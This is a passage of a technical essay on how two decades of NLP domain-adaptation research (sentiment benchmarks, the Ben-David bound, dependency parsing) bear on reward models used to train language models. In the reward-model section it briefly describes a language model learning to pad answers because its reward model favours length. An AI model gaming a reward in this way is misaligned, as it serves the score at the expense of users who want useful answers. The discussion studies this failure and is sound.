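# Lessons from two decades of NLP domain adaptation for transferring learned values

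## Domain adaptation and learned reward models: the background

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with the common case where a model learns from one kind of data but has to work on another, for which there are few or no labels. Researchers in speech recognition and in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that analyses or produces human language, have worked on this problem since the 1990s, most intensively since 2006. The problem now also arises with reward models, which score a piece of text by how much people would like it. Developers of large language models train reward models and then use the scores to train the language model itself. A reward model learns from particular people's judgements of particular texts. If those people were English speakers rating general conversation, and the language model has to answer medical questions in Korean,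 the reward model is scoring text outside the domain of its training data, and two decades of NLP research are relevant to predicting how well it will do.

### Why a model fails on unfamiliar text

Good results on held-out examples predict good results in use only if both sets of examples come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of text. For a long time, NLP training data came mostly from newspapers, above all the Wall Street Journal, largely because that was the annotated text available. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, measured how much accuracy drops on other kinds of text. She used Journal text to train part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Her best tagger labeled 97.9% of words correctly in other Journal articles, 92.2% in emails, and 67.2% in a sample of Twitter posts.

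Unknown words explain much of the last figure, since about half the words in that sample never occurred in the training text. But on a second sample of Twitter posts, with 28% unknown words, the same tagger scored 92.3%. Once Plank excluded the worst Twitter sample and some foreign-language texts, the share of unknown words no longer predicted accuracy. Texts also differ in grammar and authorship. Imperatives are about a hundred times as common in one collection of web text as in newswire, and her tagger did slightly worse on reviews by people under 35 than on those by people over 45, although the younger group used no more unknown words.

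Two samples of Twitter can differ this much, so "Twitter" is a poor name for a domain, and Plank argued that the term "domain" is itself overloaded. Researchers have used it to mean topic, genre, style and medium, often several at once. She proposed a "variety space" instead, in which each text is a point and a dataset is a sample of texts and labels from some region. The space has many dimensions, including dialect, topic, genre, and the writer's age and gender. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, added annotator bias to the dimensions and pointed out that even the Journal corpus, which the field treats as pure news, contains reviews and some prose. The criticism seems right, but it is hard to act on because nobody knows how many dimensions there are or what they all measure. Researchers therefore still use "domain", usually to mean the contents of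 a named dataset.

The *source domain* is the one with plentiful labels, and the *target domain* is the one where the model has to work. In *supervised* adaptation, the developer also has a small number of labelled target examples. In *unsupervised* adaptation, the developer has only raw target text, which is often free. One way to use raw text is *pseudo-labelling*, in which a model labels the target examples and its guesses, typically the confident ones, then serve as training data. The danger is that confident mistakes enter the training set too.

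### Three kinds of shift

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard definitions of three ways two domains can differ. Under *covariate shift*, the input texts change but the labelling rule stays the same. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of texts within each label stays the same. Under *concept shift*, the labelling rule changes, so the same text should get a different label.

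Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) observed that "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. A classifier trained on film reviews learns to treat the word as positive and will therefore misjudge it in car reviews. This is concept shift, and it is hard to notice because the word is familiar and the model may well be confident.

A word of praise that is missing from the training data is an example of covariate shift. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) reproduces a favourable book review that calls a plot "totally heartwrenching". A classifier trained on reviews of kitchen equipment will rarely, if ever, have encountered the word. Its meaning is clear, though, and unlabelled book reviews might be enough for a model to learn it, because the word will tend to appear near other words of praise.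 Label shift would occur if nine in ten film reviews were favourable but only half of car reviews were. A model trained on the film reviews might learn to guess "favourable" in doubtful cases, and it would then make that guess too often on car reviews, even if every word kept its meaning.

Whether a shift is covariate or concept shift depends on the model's input. Turney built his program to work on two-word phrases for this reason. "Unpredictable steering" does not conflict with "unpredictable plot", and film reviews do not contain it, so the shift becomes covariate. Some concept shift is therefore only missing context, though two words do not always supply enough. Turney's program used no labelled reviews and scored phrases by how often they occur near "excellent" and "poor" on the web. It judged 84% of car reviews and 66% of film reviews correctly. In one failure, a five-star review of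 *The Matrix*, the phrase "more evil" counted heavily against the film, although the reviewer was admiring the villain.

Much of NLP defines a domain in a way that excludes concept shift, a change in the labelling rule. Ramponi and Plank define a domain by its inputs alone and treat the labelling rule as part of the "task", which domain adaptation holds fixed between source and target. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a labelling rule. Their definition is more useful for human preferences, where the labelling rule itself is in doubt.

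### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues asked when a classifier trained on the source can do well on the target. Their answer holds for every classifier in whatever class the developer has chosen, say all linear classifiers over a fixed list of words:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ*

(The full version has a further term for the finite size of the samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

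Source error is the share of source examples that the classifier gets wrong, and it can be measured with held-out source labels. The distance d depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate on source text and at some rate on target text, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. It can be approximated without task labels by training a classifier to distinguish source texts from target texts and converting its error rate e into a distance of 2(1 − 2e). The distance is 0 if this classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors. This estimate is, if anything, too low.

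The last term, the joint error λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach, and h* is the classifier that reaches it. The target error of any classifier h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. Combining these inequalities leaves the source and target errors of h* in the bound, and their sum is λ*.

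Suppose that 2% of reviews in each domain depend entirely on the word "unpredictable". A classifier that counts the word as praise gets 2% of the car reviews wrong, and one that counts it as a complaint gets 2% of the film reviews wrong, so λ* is at least 0.02 whatever the training method. Measuring λ* requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt. They assumed that λ* was negligible for product reviews because a classifier with positive weights on all positive words would work in every domain. Turney's example counts against that, though probably not by much.

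*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) presented an earlier version of the theory, with measurements that can be put into the bound. The measurements come from moving a part-of-speech tagger from the Wall Street Journal to biomedical abstracts, with three ways of turning words into features: the original features, a random compression of them, and structural correspondence learning, which relates the vocabularies of the two domains through features common to both. The fourth column below is simple arithmetic on the second and third.

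| Features | Source loss | Distance d | Source loss + ½ d | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.90 | 0.253 |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.37 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.18 | 0.216 |

With the original features, a distance of 1.796 means that a classifier could tell financial from biomedical text with about 5% error. The bound then allows a target error of 90% or more, while the real error was 25%. In the other two rows, the sum is below the real error. This does not refute the theorem, because the fourth column omits λ*, the distance is an underestimate, and the source loss is a stand-in for the error rate. But it does show that the bound should not be used to predict target error. Ben-David and colleagues made the same point about their later experiments on reviews, where the calculated curves had roughly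 the same shape as the real error curves but the wrong height.

The bound shows several separate ways adaptation can fail. Random compression made the two kinds of text nearly indistinguishable but ruined the tagger, so a small distance between domains does not by itself ensure good transfer. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that even a small distance and a small source error together do not guarantee a small target error. The theory also implies a limit on the value of source data when target labels exist. Ben-David and colleagues calculated that, with 1,600 word features and a gap between domains typical of the product reviews, it is better to discard the source data, however much there is, once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews.

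### How a reward model learns

The raw material is a preference dataset: prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades, because a person who cannot say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 can often say which of two answers is better. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

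P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The reward model is a neural network, normally a language model with a new output layer, that produces r. The loss for each pair in the dataset is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Suppose the network scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the implied chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if the annotator preferred B, and the adjustment is larger in the second case.

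Only differences between scores within a prompt matter, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would have given the same result. This means the scores have no natural zero, and a 1.5 on one prompt cannot be compared with a 1.5 on another. As Zhao notes, the sensible tests of a reward model are therefore its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration, and what happens when someone uses it.

A reward model can be treated as a binary classifier of pairs of responses, so the terms of the bound carry over. Source error becomes the share of source pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Label shift in the strict sense nearly disappears, because the order of responses within a pair is arbitrary and can always be set so that half the labels point each way. Covariate and concept shift remain. The division into terms is still useful, but the numerical bound would not be, because its distance term grows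 with the flexibility of the model class and large neural networks are very flexible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's starting behaviour. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.) The reinforcement learning creates its own domain shift, because annotators compared responses from an early model, and the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those as training proceeds. Zhao uses length as an example. If annotators often preferred detailed answers because the terse ones left out something important, the reward model may learn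 to score long answers highly, and the language model may then learn to pad.

The term "learned values" applies here only in a limited sense. Zhao calls the reward a modelling device and "not the same thing as human values", and notes that the labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise, and real disagreement. The network holds a compressed record of which responses particular people chose, given particular prompts and instructions, some of which reflects what those people care about.

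### Reward models among judges, rubrics and checks

Reward models of this kind are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to human feedback. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the check can supply the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) and have a language model judge each response against them. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). The survey also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers.

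*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping scalar reward models altogether. It uses rules and test cases where those suffice. Elsewhere, the language model itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and trained to judge well with what the paper describes as a minimal set of human annotations. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, describes a general move from scores alone to models that write out their reasons, because a bare score is opaque.

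Still, it is too early to dismiss the older kind. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a learned Bradley–Terry reward as the typical basis of alignment, though it also cites evidence that such models are brittle guides to the quality of the language models trained on them. Work on reward models also continues. The references in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) include Skywork-Reward-V2, a new effort to scale up preference data, and RewardBench 2, a new benchmark, both from a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

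Rubrics do not remove the domain problem. They put part of the labelling rule into words that people can read and edit, which helps if the rule has to change. But the judge model's interpretation of those words is still learned. Shan and Shao give the example of "respectfulness", which in Japanese or Korean depends on honorific forms and on who is speaking to whom. They also cite a study in which judge models' verdicts agreed only weakly across languages (a kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only the automatic check of a mathematical answer does not depend on the audience, and it covers little besides correctness.

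### What changes when a reward model changes domain

The prompts may change, for example from general chat to law. This looks like covariate shift, and a reward model may still work if good legal answers resemble good answers elsewhere, but that isn't guaranteed. Zhao gives a short proof that two labelling rules can agree on every input the source covers and disagree on every input it doesn't, so no amount of source data can distinguish them.

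The style of the responses may change as well, either because a different language model wrote them or because training has changed the original one. How well the reward model works on the new responses depends largely on which responses the annotators compared. If every rejected response was obviously bad, the reward model may have learned to detect bad formatting and clumsy refusals but very little about subtle factual errors, which could be the only errors a stronger language model still makes.

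In preference data, concept shift appears as identical pairs of responses with opposite labels. A doctor and a casual rater can read the same two medical answers and choose differently. The same rater can choose differently after the company rewrites the instructions to favour short answers over thorough ones (annotation guidelines earlier caused similar problems in parsing). Users in different places may also really want different things, such as more deference or blunter advice. If two groups of annotators disagree on 10% of identical pairs, λ* is at least 0.10, even though a classifier that compares the texts of the two datasets will find no difference between them.

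The causes still matter because they call for different responses. If labels differ because the instructions changed, the difference isn't evidence about anyone's values, and a developer who knows about the change can correct for it. If one group of annotators has more expertise, that is a reason to trust its labels over the other group's. If the groups want different things, the difference is not an error in either dataset, and a model that averages the two may suit neither group.

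Turney's two-word phrases suggest that one remedy is to add the missing context to the input. Shan and Shao propose something similar for rubrics, with criteria that depend on the language, dialect, relation between the speakers and social setting as well as the prompt. A reward model could in principle take the annotator's instructions as input in the same way. Part of the concept shift would then become covariate shift, which can at least be detected in unlabelled data. This requires that someone knew which circumstances mattered and recorded them when the labels were collected, and Plank objected to the word "domain" because mostly nobody has done so.

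## Sentiment in product reviews: structural correspondence learning and its successors

Raw text from the target domain can help with covariate shift, and it has helped most in classifying product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. This research began in 2006 with structural correspondence learning, which uses raw text to find unfamiliar words in the target domain that behave like familiar words in the source domain, so that a classifier can treat them alike. Most later methods develop that idea, and in a way, so does language model pretraining.

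### How structural correspondence learning works

*Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) explains its method with the phrase "with normal signal transduction", from a biomedical abstract. "Signal" is a noun here, but a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal labels it an adjective. Other abstracts contain phrases such as "the signal required to" and "essential signal for". In the Journal, words such as "investment" and "jail" come before "required" and "for", and the labelled Journal text marks them as nouns. So the tagger should probably treat "signal" the way it treats "investment".

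The method makes that connection in four steps. The developer first chooses *pivot features*, such as "the next word is *required*", which are frequent in both domains and behave the same way in both. Blitzer and colleagues used words that occur more than 50 times in each domain's raw text. Pivots also have to be relevant to the task. A set made up only of words like "the", which are common in any English text, would not separate nouns from adjectives.

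The second step is to train a linear classifier for each pivot to predict from the surrounding features whether the pivot is present. The labels come from the raw text, so this needs no annotation. The classifier for "the next word is *required*" can't use any feature of the next word, since that would reveal the answer. Each classifier learns a weight for every feature it uses. In the classifier for "required", "signal" gets a positive weight because of the biomedical text, and "investment" gets one because of the Journal.

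These weights form a matrix W, with a row for each feature and a column for each pivot. The rows for "signal" and "investment" are similar, even if no text contains both words. A singular value decomposition, W = UDVᵀ, finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in W. Keeping the first h columns of U gives a projection θ that turns any feature vector x into h numbers, θx. Blitzer and colleagues set h to 25 for each type of feature. One of the directions had "company", "investors", "receptors" and "lesions" at one end and "political", "short-term", "metastatic" and "neuronal" at the other. It separated nouns from adjectives in both domains, although the decomposition used no labels.

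Finally, the developer appends θx to the original features and trains the tagger on labelled source text as usual. The tagger learns from "investment" that a word at one end of that direction is likely to be a noun, and it can apply this to "signal", which lies near the same end.

The method depends on pivots having the same meaning in both domains. If "unpredictable" were a pivot between film and car reviews, the method would link complaints about cars to praise for films. It can correct how a classifier treats unfamiliar words, but not how it treats familiar words whose meaning has changed.

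### The first test: biomedical abstracts

Blitzer and colleagues trained a tagger on 39,832 labelled Journal sentences and tested it on 561 sentences from biomedical abstracts. It labelled 87.9% of the words correctly without adaptation and 88.9% with structural correspondence learning. A related method that used raw text only from the target domain reached 88.4%. As one would expect from a remedy for unfamiliar vocabulary, most of the improvement came from words that the labelled Journal text did not contain. Accuracy on those words rose from 68.4% to 72.0%.

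A tagger trained on just 500 labelled biomedical sentences, with no Journal data, scored 94.5%. Adaptation had closed about 15% of the gap between the unadapted tagger and this one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adapted tagger, because the biomedical annotators used two tags that the Journal lacks, one of them for hyphens. These tags cover 1.8% of the test words, and a tagger trained on the Journal gets all of them wrong. This is in effect a small change in the labelling rule, which a tagger can't learn from unlabelled text. But even if the biomedical tagger had also got all those words wrong, it would have scored well above the adapted one.

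The source data still helped. The tagger trained on 500 biomedical sentences reached 95.6% when it also used the unadapted Journal tagger's predictions as features, and 96.1% when it used the adapted Journal tagger's predictions instead.

For moving a reward model to a new subject, a few hundred labelled comparisons may be more useful than clever adaptation, but the tagging result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A sentence in the test set has about 23 words, and each word has its own label, so 500 sentences provide over 11,000 labels, while 500 comparisons provide only 500.

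### The Amazon benchmark

A year later, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, applied the method to sentiment. They collected more than 340,000 Amazon reviews of 25 types of product. Most later work uses only four types (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews of each and several thousand unlabelled ones. The labels usually come from the reviewers' star ratings, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. These four domains give twelve ordered pairs of source and target.

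Frequent words make poor pivots for this task because most of them express no opinion. The 2007 version therefore chooses, from the words frequent in both domains, those with the highest *mutual information* with the source labels. This measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label. With balanced classes, a word that occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones has a mutual information of about 0.07 bits, out of a possible 1. A word that occurs in 90% of both has none. The method therefore selects "excellent" rather than "the" as a pivot, which can then link a kitchen word such as "sturdy" to a DVD word such as "thrilling". Because the calculation uses only source labels, it cannot detect a pivot that has the opposite meaning in the target domain.

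According to *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, this reduced the *adaptation loss*, the extra error that comes from training on a domain other than the target, by an average of 46% relative to an unadapted classifier and 30% relative to the original form of the method. Suppose a classifier trained on target labels gets 15% of reviews wrong and an unadapted one gets 25% wrong. The loss is 10 percentage points, and cutting it by 46% brings the error to 20.4%.

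The paper also found that the distance d from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a measure of domain similarity, correlated closely with how well a classifier would transfer. Estimating d takes no target labels, so a developer who can annotate only a few domains could use it to choose the ones that would transfer best to the rest.

### Autoencoders and neural pivots

*Spectral feature alignment* (2010) keeps the pivots but drops the separate predictors. It builds a graph linking domain-specific words to the pivots they occur with, then groups those words into clusters that span both domains.

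Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, replaced pivots with a *denoising autoencoder*, a neural network that receives a review with many of its words deleted at random and is trained to restore them. The best deletion rate was usually 80%. The network can restore a missing word only by learning which other words tend to accompany it. Its internal features then replace the original words as the input to a linear classifier. Structural correspondence learning works on one pair of domains at a time, but the autoencoder can learn from all the domains together, and Glorot and colleagues found that this transferred better.

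The average error over the twelve pairs fell from 24.3% to 16.7%. For each target domain, the new classifier trained on one of the source domains did better than a plain classifier trained on the target's own labels. This comparison somewhat favors the source labels, because the plain classifier did not have the improved features.

Glorot and colleagues' features improved transfer even though they made the two domains easier to tell apart than the raw words did, whereas the bound suggests that good features should make them harder to tell apart. They explain this by saying that the network had separated information about the product from information about the opinion. When they trained classifiers that select only the most useful features, those selected for recognising the domain overlapped much less with those selected for recognising sentiment than with the raw words. A classifier can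 ignore features that identify the domain if it has others that carry the sentiment. So a distance that predicts transfer between domains when the features are fixed may be a bad guide for choosing between sets of features.

Training such a network could take up to two days. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, reduced this to a few minutes with almost the same accuracy. They replaced each layer of the network with a single matrix W, which maps a damaged review x̃ to a reconstruction of the original x, and chose W to minimise the average of ‖x − Wx̃‖². If each word disappears with probability p, there is no need to generate any damaged reviews, because the average over infinitely many of them has an exact solution:

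W = E[P] E[Q]⁻¹

Both matrices come from S, a table of how often each pair of words occurs in the same review. The entry of E[P] for words a and b is (1 − p)S_ab, because b contributes only if it survives in the damaged copy. The entry of E[Q] is (1 − p)²S_ab if a and b are different words, because both have to survive, and (1 − p)S_aa if they are the same word. Chen and colleagues then passed the result through a non-linear function and repeated the procedure for several layers.

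The formula shows that the first layer learns only from co-occurrence, which the pivot predictors also learn from. Chen and colleagues give the example of "energy efficient", a phrase that does not appear in the book reviews used to train the classifier. In kitchen reviews it tends to occur with words such as "good" and "love", so the reconstruction associates it with them, and the classifier can give it a positive weight.

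Ziser and Reichart (2017) combined the two approaches in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*. Their network receives the non-pivot words of a review and predicts which pivots occur in it. In the version that performed better, each pivot's output weights are a fixed vector, learned beforehand from raw text, that reflects the pivot's meaning. "Great" and "excellent" have similar vectors, so reviews that contain either word get similar internal features.

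Ziser and Reichart also ran the older methods under the same conditions as their own, whereas earlier papers had used different test sets and preprocessing. Structural correspondence learning scored only 1.2 percentage points above no adaptation, at 74.3% against 73.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 report that it recovered 46% of the adaptation loss. A gain of 1.2 points would be 46% of the loss only if the loss were under 3 points, and Ziser and Reichart's own network gained 5. Their version of the data, in which the unlabelled reviews were mostly positive, may explain some of the difference.

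### Pretraining as adaptation

BERT, a language model from 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books by predicting words that its developers had masked. This is close to the denoising task, except that BERT also uses the order of the words and learned from far more text. A developer can continue the pretraining on raw text from the target domain and then train on source labels. According to *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021), Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2020 that continuing the pretraining in phases, first on text from the domain and then on text from the task itself, improves results further.

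Karouzos and colleagues tested continued pretraining on the Amazon benchmark and added a refinement. A model that stops predicting masked target words once it begins to learn the task may drift towards the source domain. They therefore trained on both at once:

L = λ L_task(source) + (1 − λ) L_mask(target)

The first loss is the error in classifying labelled source reviews, the second is the error in predicting masked words in target reviews, and λ (not the λ* of the bound) is the proportion of source examples in each batch.

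The table gives average accuracy over the twelve pairs. Only figures from the same study are strictly comparable. The figure for spectral feature alignment comes from its original paper, which split the data differently.

| Method | Figures from | Unadapted (%) | Adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral feature alignment | Glorot and colleagues | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Glorot and colleagues | 75.7 | 83.3 |
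| Structural correspondence learning | Ziser and Reichart | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' fast autoencoder | Ziser and Reichart | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| Neural pivots | Ziser and Reichart | 73.1 | 78.1 |
| BERT, continued pretraining | Karouzos and colleagues | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| BERT, continued pretraining and combined loss | Karouzos and colleagues | 89.9 | 91.7 |

The largest improvement in the table, 14 to 17 points, came from replacing word lists with BERT, without any adaptation. Adaptation then added little, and the 0.9 points from continued pretraining alone are not much more than the typical variation between training runs. Some of the older techniques did worse than unadapted BERT. A pivot method built on BERT scored 87.5%, and domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the domain, scored 87.7%.

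Calling BERT "unadapted" is a little misleading, though. Its classifier was trained without target reviews, but BERT itself was pretrained on Wikipedia and several thousand books, which contain most of the words that reviewers use. Pretraining had already done what structural correspondence learning was designed to do, without anyone having to specify the target domain.

Larger language models don't need source labels either. *UniGen* (2024) prompted GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, to classify reviews from a newer Amazon collection. It got 89.2% of book reviews, 88.7% of electronics reviews and 92.1% of home and kitchen reviews right, but only 68.3% of appliance reviews. Published scores on the original four domains are hard to find for models from 2025 and 2026. GPT2-XL is very weak by their standards, so its results are best read as a lower limit for them. Researchers still use the original benchmark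 to compare adaptation methods, for example in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025), but it now leaves little room for one method to outperform another.

A reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, so it inherits this advantage. If it does badly on medical or legal answers, unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason, and more raw text from the domain will probably help less than it would have in 2007.

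### Why reviews were a favourable case

The labelling rule hardly changed from one domain to another. Every label came from the same five-star scale on the same website, and the person who wrote the review also chose the rating. Some words change meaning between domains, but a review usually contains several other clues to its sentiment. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a BERT classifier given labels only for kitchen appliance reviews classified 93.2% of electronics reviews correctly, so what counts as praise can differ only a little between the two domains. There is no similar assurance that the labelling rule for preference data stays the same across domains.

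The benchmark also balances the classes, which removes label shift. In the full collection, 8% of music reviews and 38% of software reviews are negative.

The Amazon domains were also similar to each other. In *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018) scored the similarity of each pair of datasets by comparing word frequencies, with 1 meaning identical distributions. The four Amazon domains scored between 0.86 and 0.94 with each other, and between 0.74 and 0.81 with two collections of tweets. *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024) calls the Amazon domains "homologous" and adds a harder test that combines product reviews with reviews of restaurants, airlines and films from other sources.

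The success may also be specific to sentiment. Ramponi and Plank knew of no one who had applied a neural pivot method to any other task, and they describe the original method's results in tagging and parsing as mixed.

### Unbalanced and distant targets

Glorot and colleagues also tested their autoencoder on 22 product types with their natural proportions of positive and negative reviews. It reduced the average error from the unadapted classifier's 14.5% to 10.9%. The corresponding errors on the balanced benchmark were higher, at 24.3% and 16.7%, but the 22-product task is easier in one respect, because calling every review positive would give an average error of only about 19%. The unadapted classifier improved on that constant guess by 4 or 5 points, and the autoencoder by about 8. The autoencoder's gain is still substantial and shows that the method did not depend on balanced classes.

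The results were much worse when Barnes and colleagues trained on the balanced Amazon reviews and tested on tweets, of which 70 to 75% were positive. They measured macro F1, which gives the positive and negative classes equal weight regardless of size. The averages below cover twelve pairs of Amazon domains and eight pairs of an Amazon domain and a tweet collection.

| Method | Amazon to Amazon (accuracy, %) | Amazon to tweets (macro F1) |
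|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' autoencoder | 76.0 | 49.9 |
| Ziser and Reichart's neural pivots | 78.1 | 59.4 |
| Barnes and colleagues' projection | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The autoencoder did better than no adaptation on all twelve Amazon pairs but on only two of the eight pairs with tweets. Neural pivots, the best method on Amazon, helped on four of those eight and made little difference on average. Barnes and colleagues' method learns separate word vectors for each domain and maps both sets into a shared space. It was the best method on every pair with tweets but well behind neural pivots on Amazon, so the Amazon ranking was a poor guide to the ranking on more distant text.

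The autoencoder failed by classifying nearly every tweet as positive. After training on DVD reviews, it misclassified 98.2% of the negative tweets in the 2016 collection and only 0.2% of the positive ones. These error rates imply an accuracy of about 71%, which looks reasonable, but its macro F1 was 43. The difference in class proportions can't be the direct cause, because a classifier trained on balanced data should, if anything, predict too many negatives on mostly positive tweets. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the distance between the domains was to blame. They also pointed to the shortness of tweets, which have 17 usable features on average, compared with 76 for an Amazon review, and so give the autoencoder much less information.

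These methods can still help when the domains are far apart. Ziser and Reichart also moved classifiers from Amazon reviews to single sentences from social media blogs, which are short and informal like tweets. Average accuracy was 65.2% without adaptation, 70.5% with structural correspondence learning, 71.7% with the autoencoder and 76.9% with neural pivots. These gains are larger than those on Amazon, perhaps because the unadapted classifier made more errors that could be corrected. The blog sentences were also closer to balanced than the tweets, at 56% positive. The blog and tweet experiments differ from each other and from the original benchmark in domain distance, text length and class balance. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear why the autoencoder helped on blogs but failed on tweets.

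Barnes and colleagues had tuned the methods on held-out source reviews, as a developer without target labels must, and good scores there did not predict the collapse. A developer could have detected it from the predictions, because a classifier that calls 99% of tweets positive is suspect even without labelled tweets. Reward models lack this warning sign, because a model that has stopped working on a new domain can still prefer the first response in a pair about half the time.

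## Parsing: the 2007 CoNLL shared task and what followed

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira reported their gains on Amazon reviews in 2007. That same year, they were on a team that tried to adapt a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Nothing the team tried improved its best parser. The other teams in the CoNLL shared task had little more success, and the main reason seems to be that the annotators of the source and target text had followed different guidelines. This is concept shift, and it can arise even when everyone agrees about what the sentences mean.

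### The task

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to its *head*, the word it depends on, and usually labels the link with a grammatical relation. *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald, 2012) gives the example "Call me if you're interested", from an email. "Call" is the root, so it has no head. "Call" is the head of "me", its direct object, and of "'re". "If", "you" and "interested" depend on "'re".

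The choice of head is partly a matter of convention. Under Universal Dependencies, a later set of guidelines, "interested" depends on "Call", while "if", "you" and "'re" depend on "interested". Four of the six words get a different head, although the two analyses describe the same grammar. A parser trained under one convention therefore scores lower when evaluated under the other.

The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) runs an annual shared task, a competition in which every team trains and tests on the same data. According to *The CoNLL 2007 Shared Task on Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, Hall and colleagues, 2007), that year's teams received about 18,600 parsed sentences from the Wall Street Journal, 200 parsed sentences from biomedical abstracts for development, and a large amount of raw text from the target domains. The organisers then tested the parsers on two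 other kinds of text, chemistry abstracts and transcripts of parents talking with a small child, using about 5,000 words of each.

The table below compares these tests with the Journal test from another part of the competition. Each score is the best any team achieved, measured as the percentage of words assigned the correct head.

| Test text | Words per sentence | Words missing from the training text (%) | Best score (%) |
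|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 23.4 | 3.1 | 90.6 |
| Chemistry abstracts | 25.6 | 31.3 | 83.4 |
| Talk with a child | 12.9 | 6.1 | 62.5 |

The transcripts were by far the hardest test, even though their sentences were short and used familiar words. Nivre and colleagues attributed this largely to main and auxiliary verbs being annotated differently in the transcripts than in the Journal. They knew about the mismatch beforehand and made that test optional. For the chemistry abstracts, they removed sentences with tags that the Journal lacks and reconciled some other differences, but noun phrases were still annotated differently in the two treebanks (collections of parsed sentences).

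### Methods that did not help

Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues (2007) describe their submission, a parser that used no adaptation, in *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing*. By their count, the parser came third of 12 teams on the chemistry abstracts (the organisers counted ten systems). It gave 80.2% of words both the right head and the right label, against 81.1% for the winner. No system in the top three was significantly better than the one ranked just below it. On the transcripts, the unadapted parser came first among the systems that used only the supplied data.

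They had tried hard to do better, as the following list shows. They worked mainly with the biomedical development text.

| What they tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing features likely to transfer badly, such as most noun-to-noun features | Small gain, only with reduced training data |
| Adding features for the position and frequency of nouns, for phrase boundaries, and for clusters of words with similar neighbours | No gain |
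| Using other parsers' predictions as features | No gain, because the predictions were less reliable on the target |
| Training three parsers on 2,000 sentences each, then a final parser on their 39,000 parses | No gain |
| Giving more weight to source sentences that resemble target text | No gain |
| Giving more weight to words that are frequent in the target | Tiny gain, not statistically significant |
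| Scaling each feature by its frequency in the target | Small gain, only with little training data |

Some of these methods helped a simpler parser or one trained on less data, but none helped the best parser when it was trained on all the data. Discarding source sentences that looked irrelevant made that parser worse.

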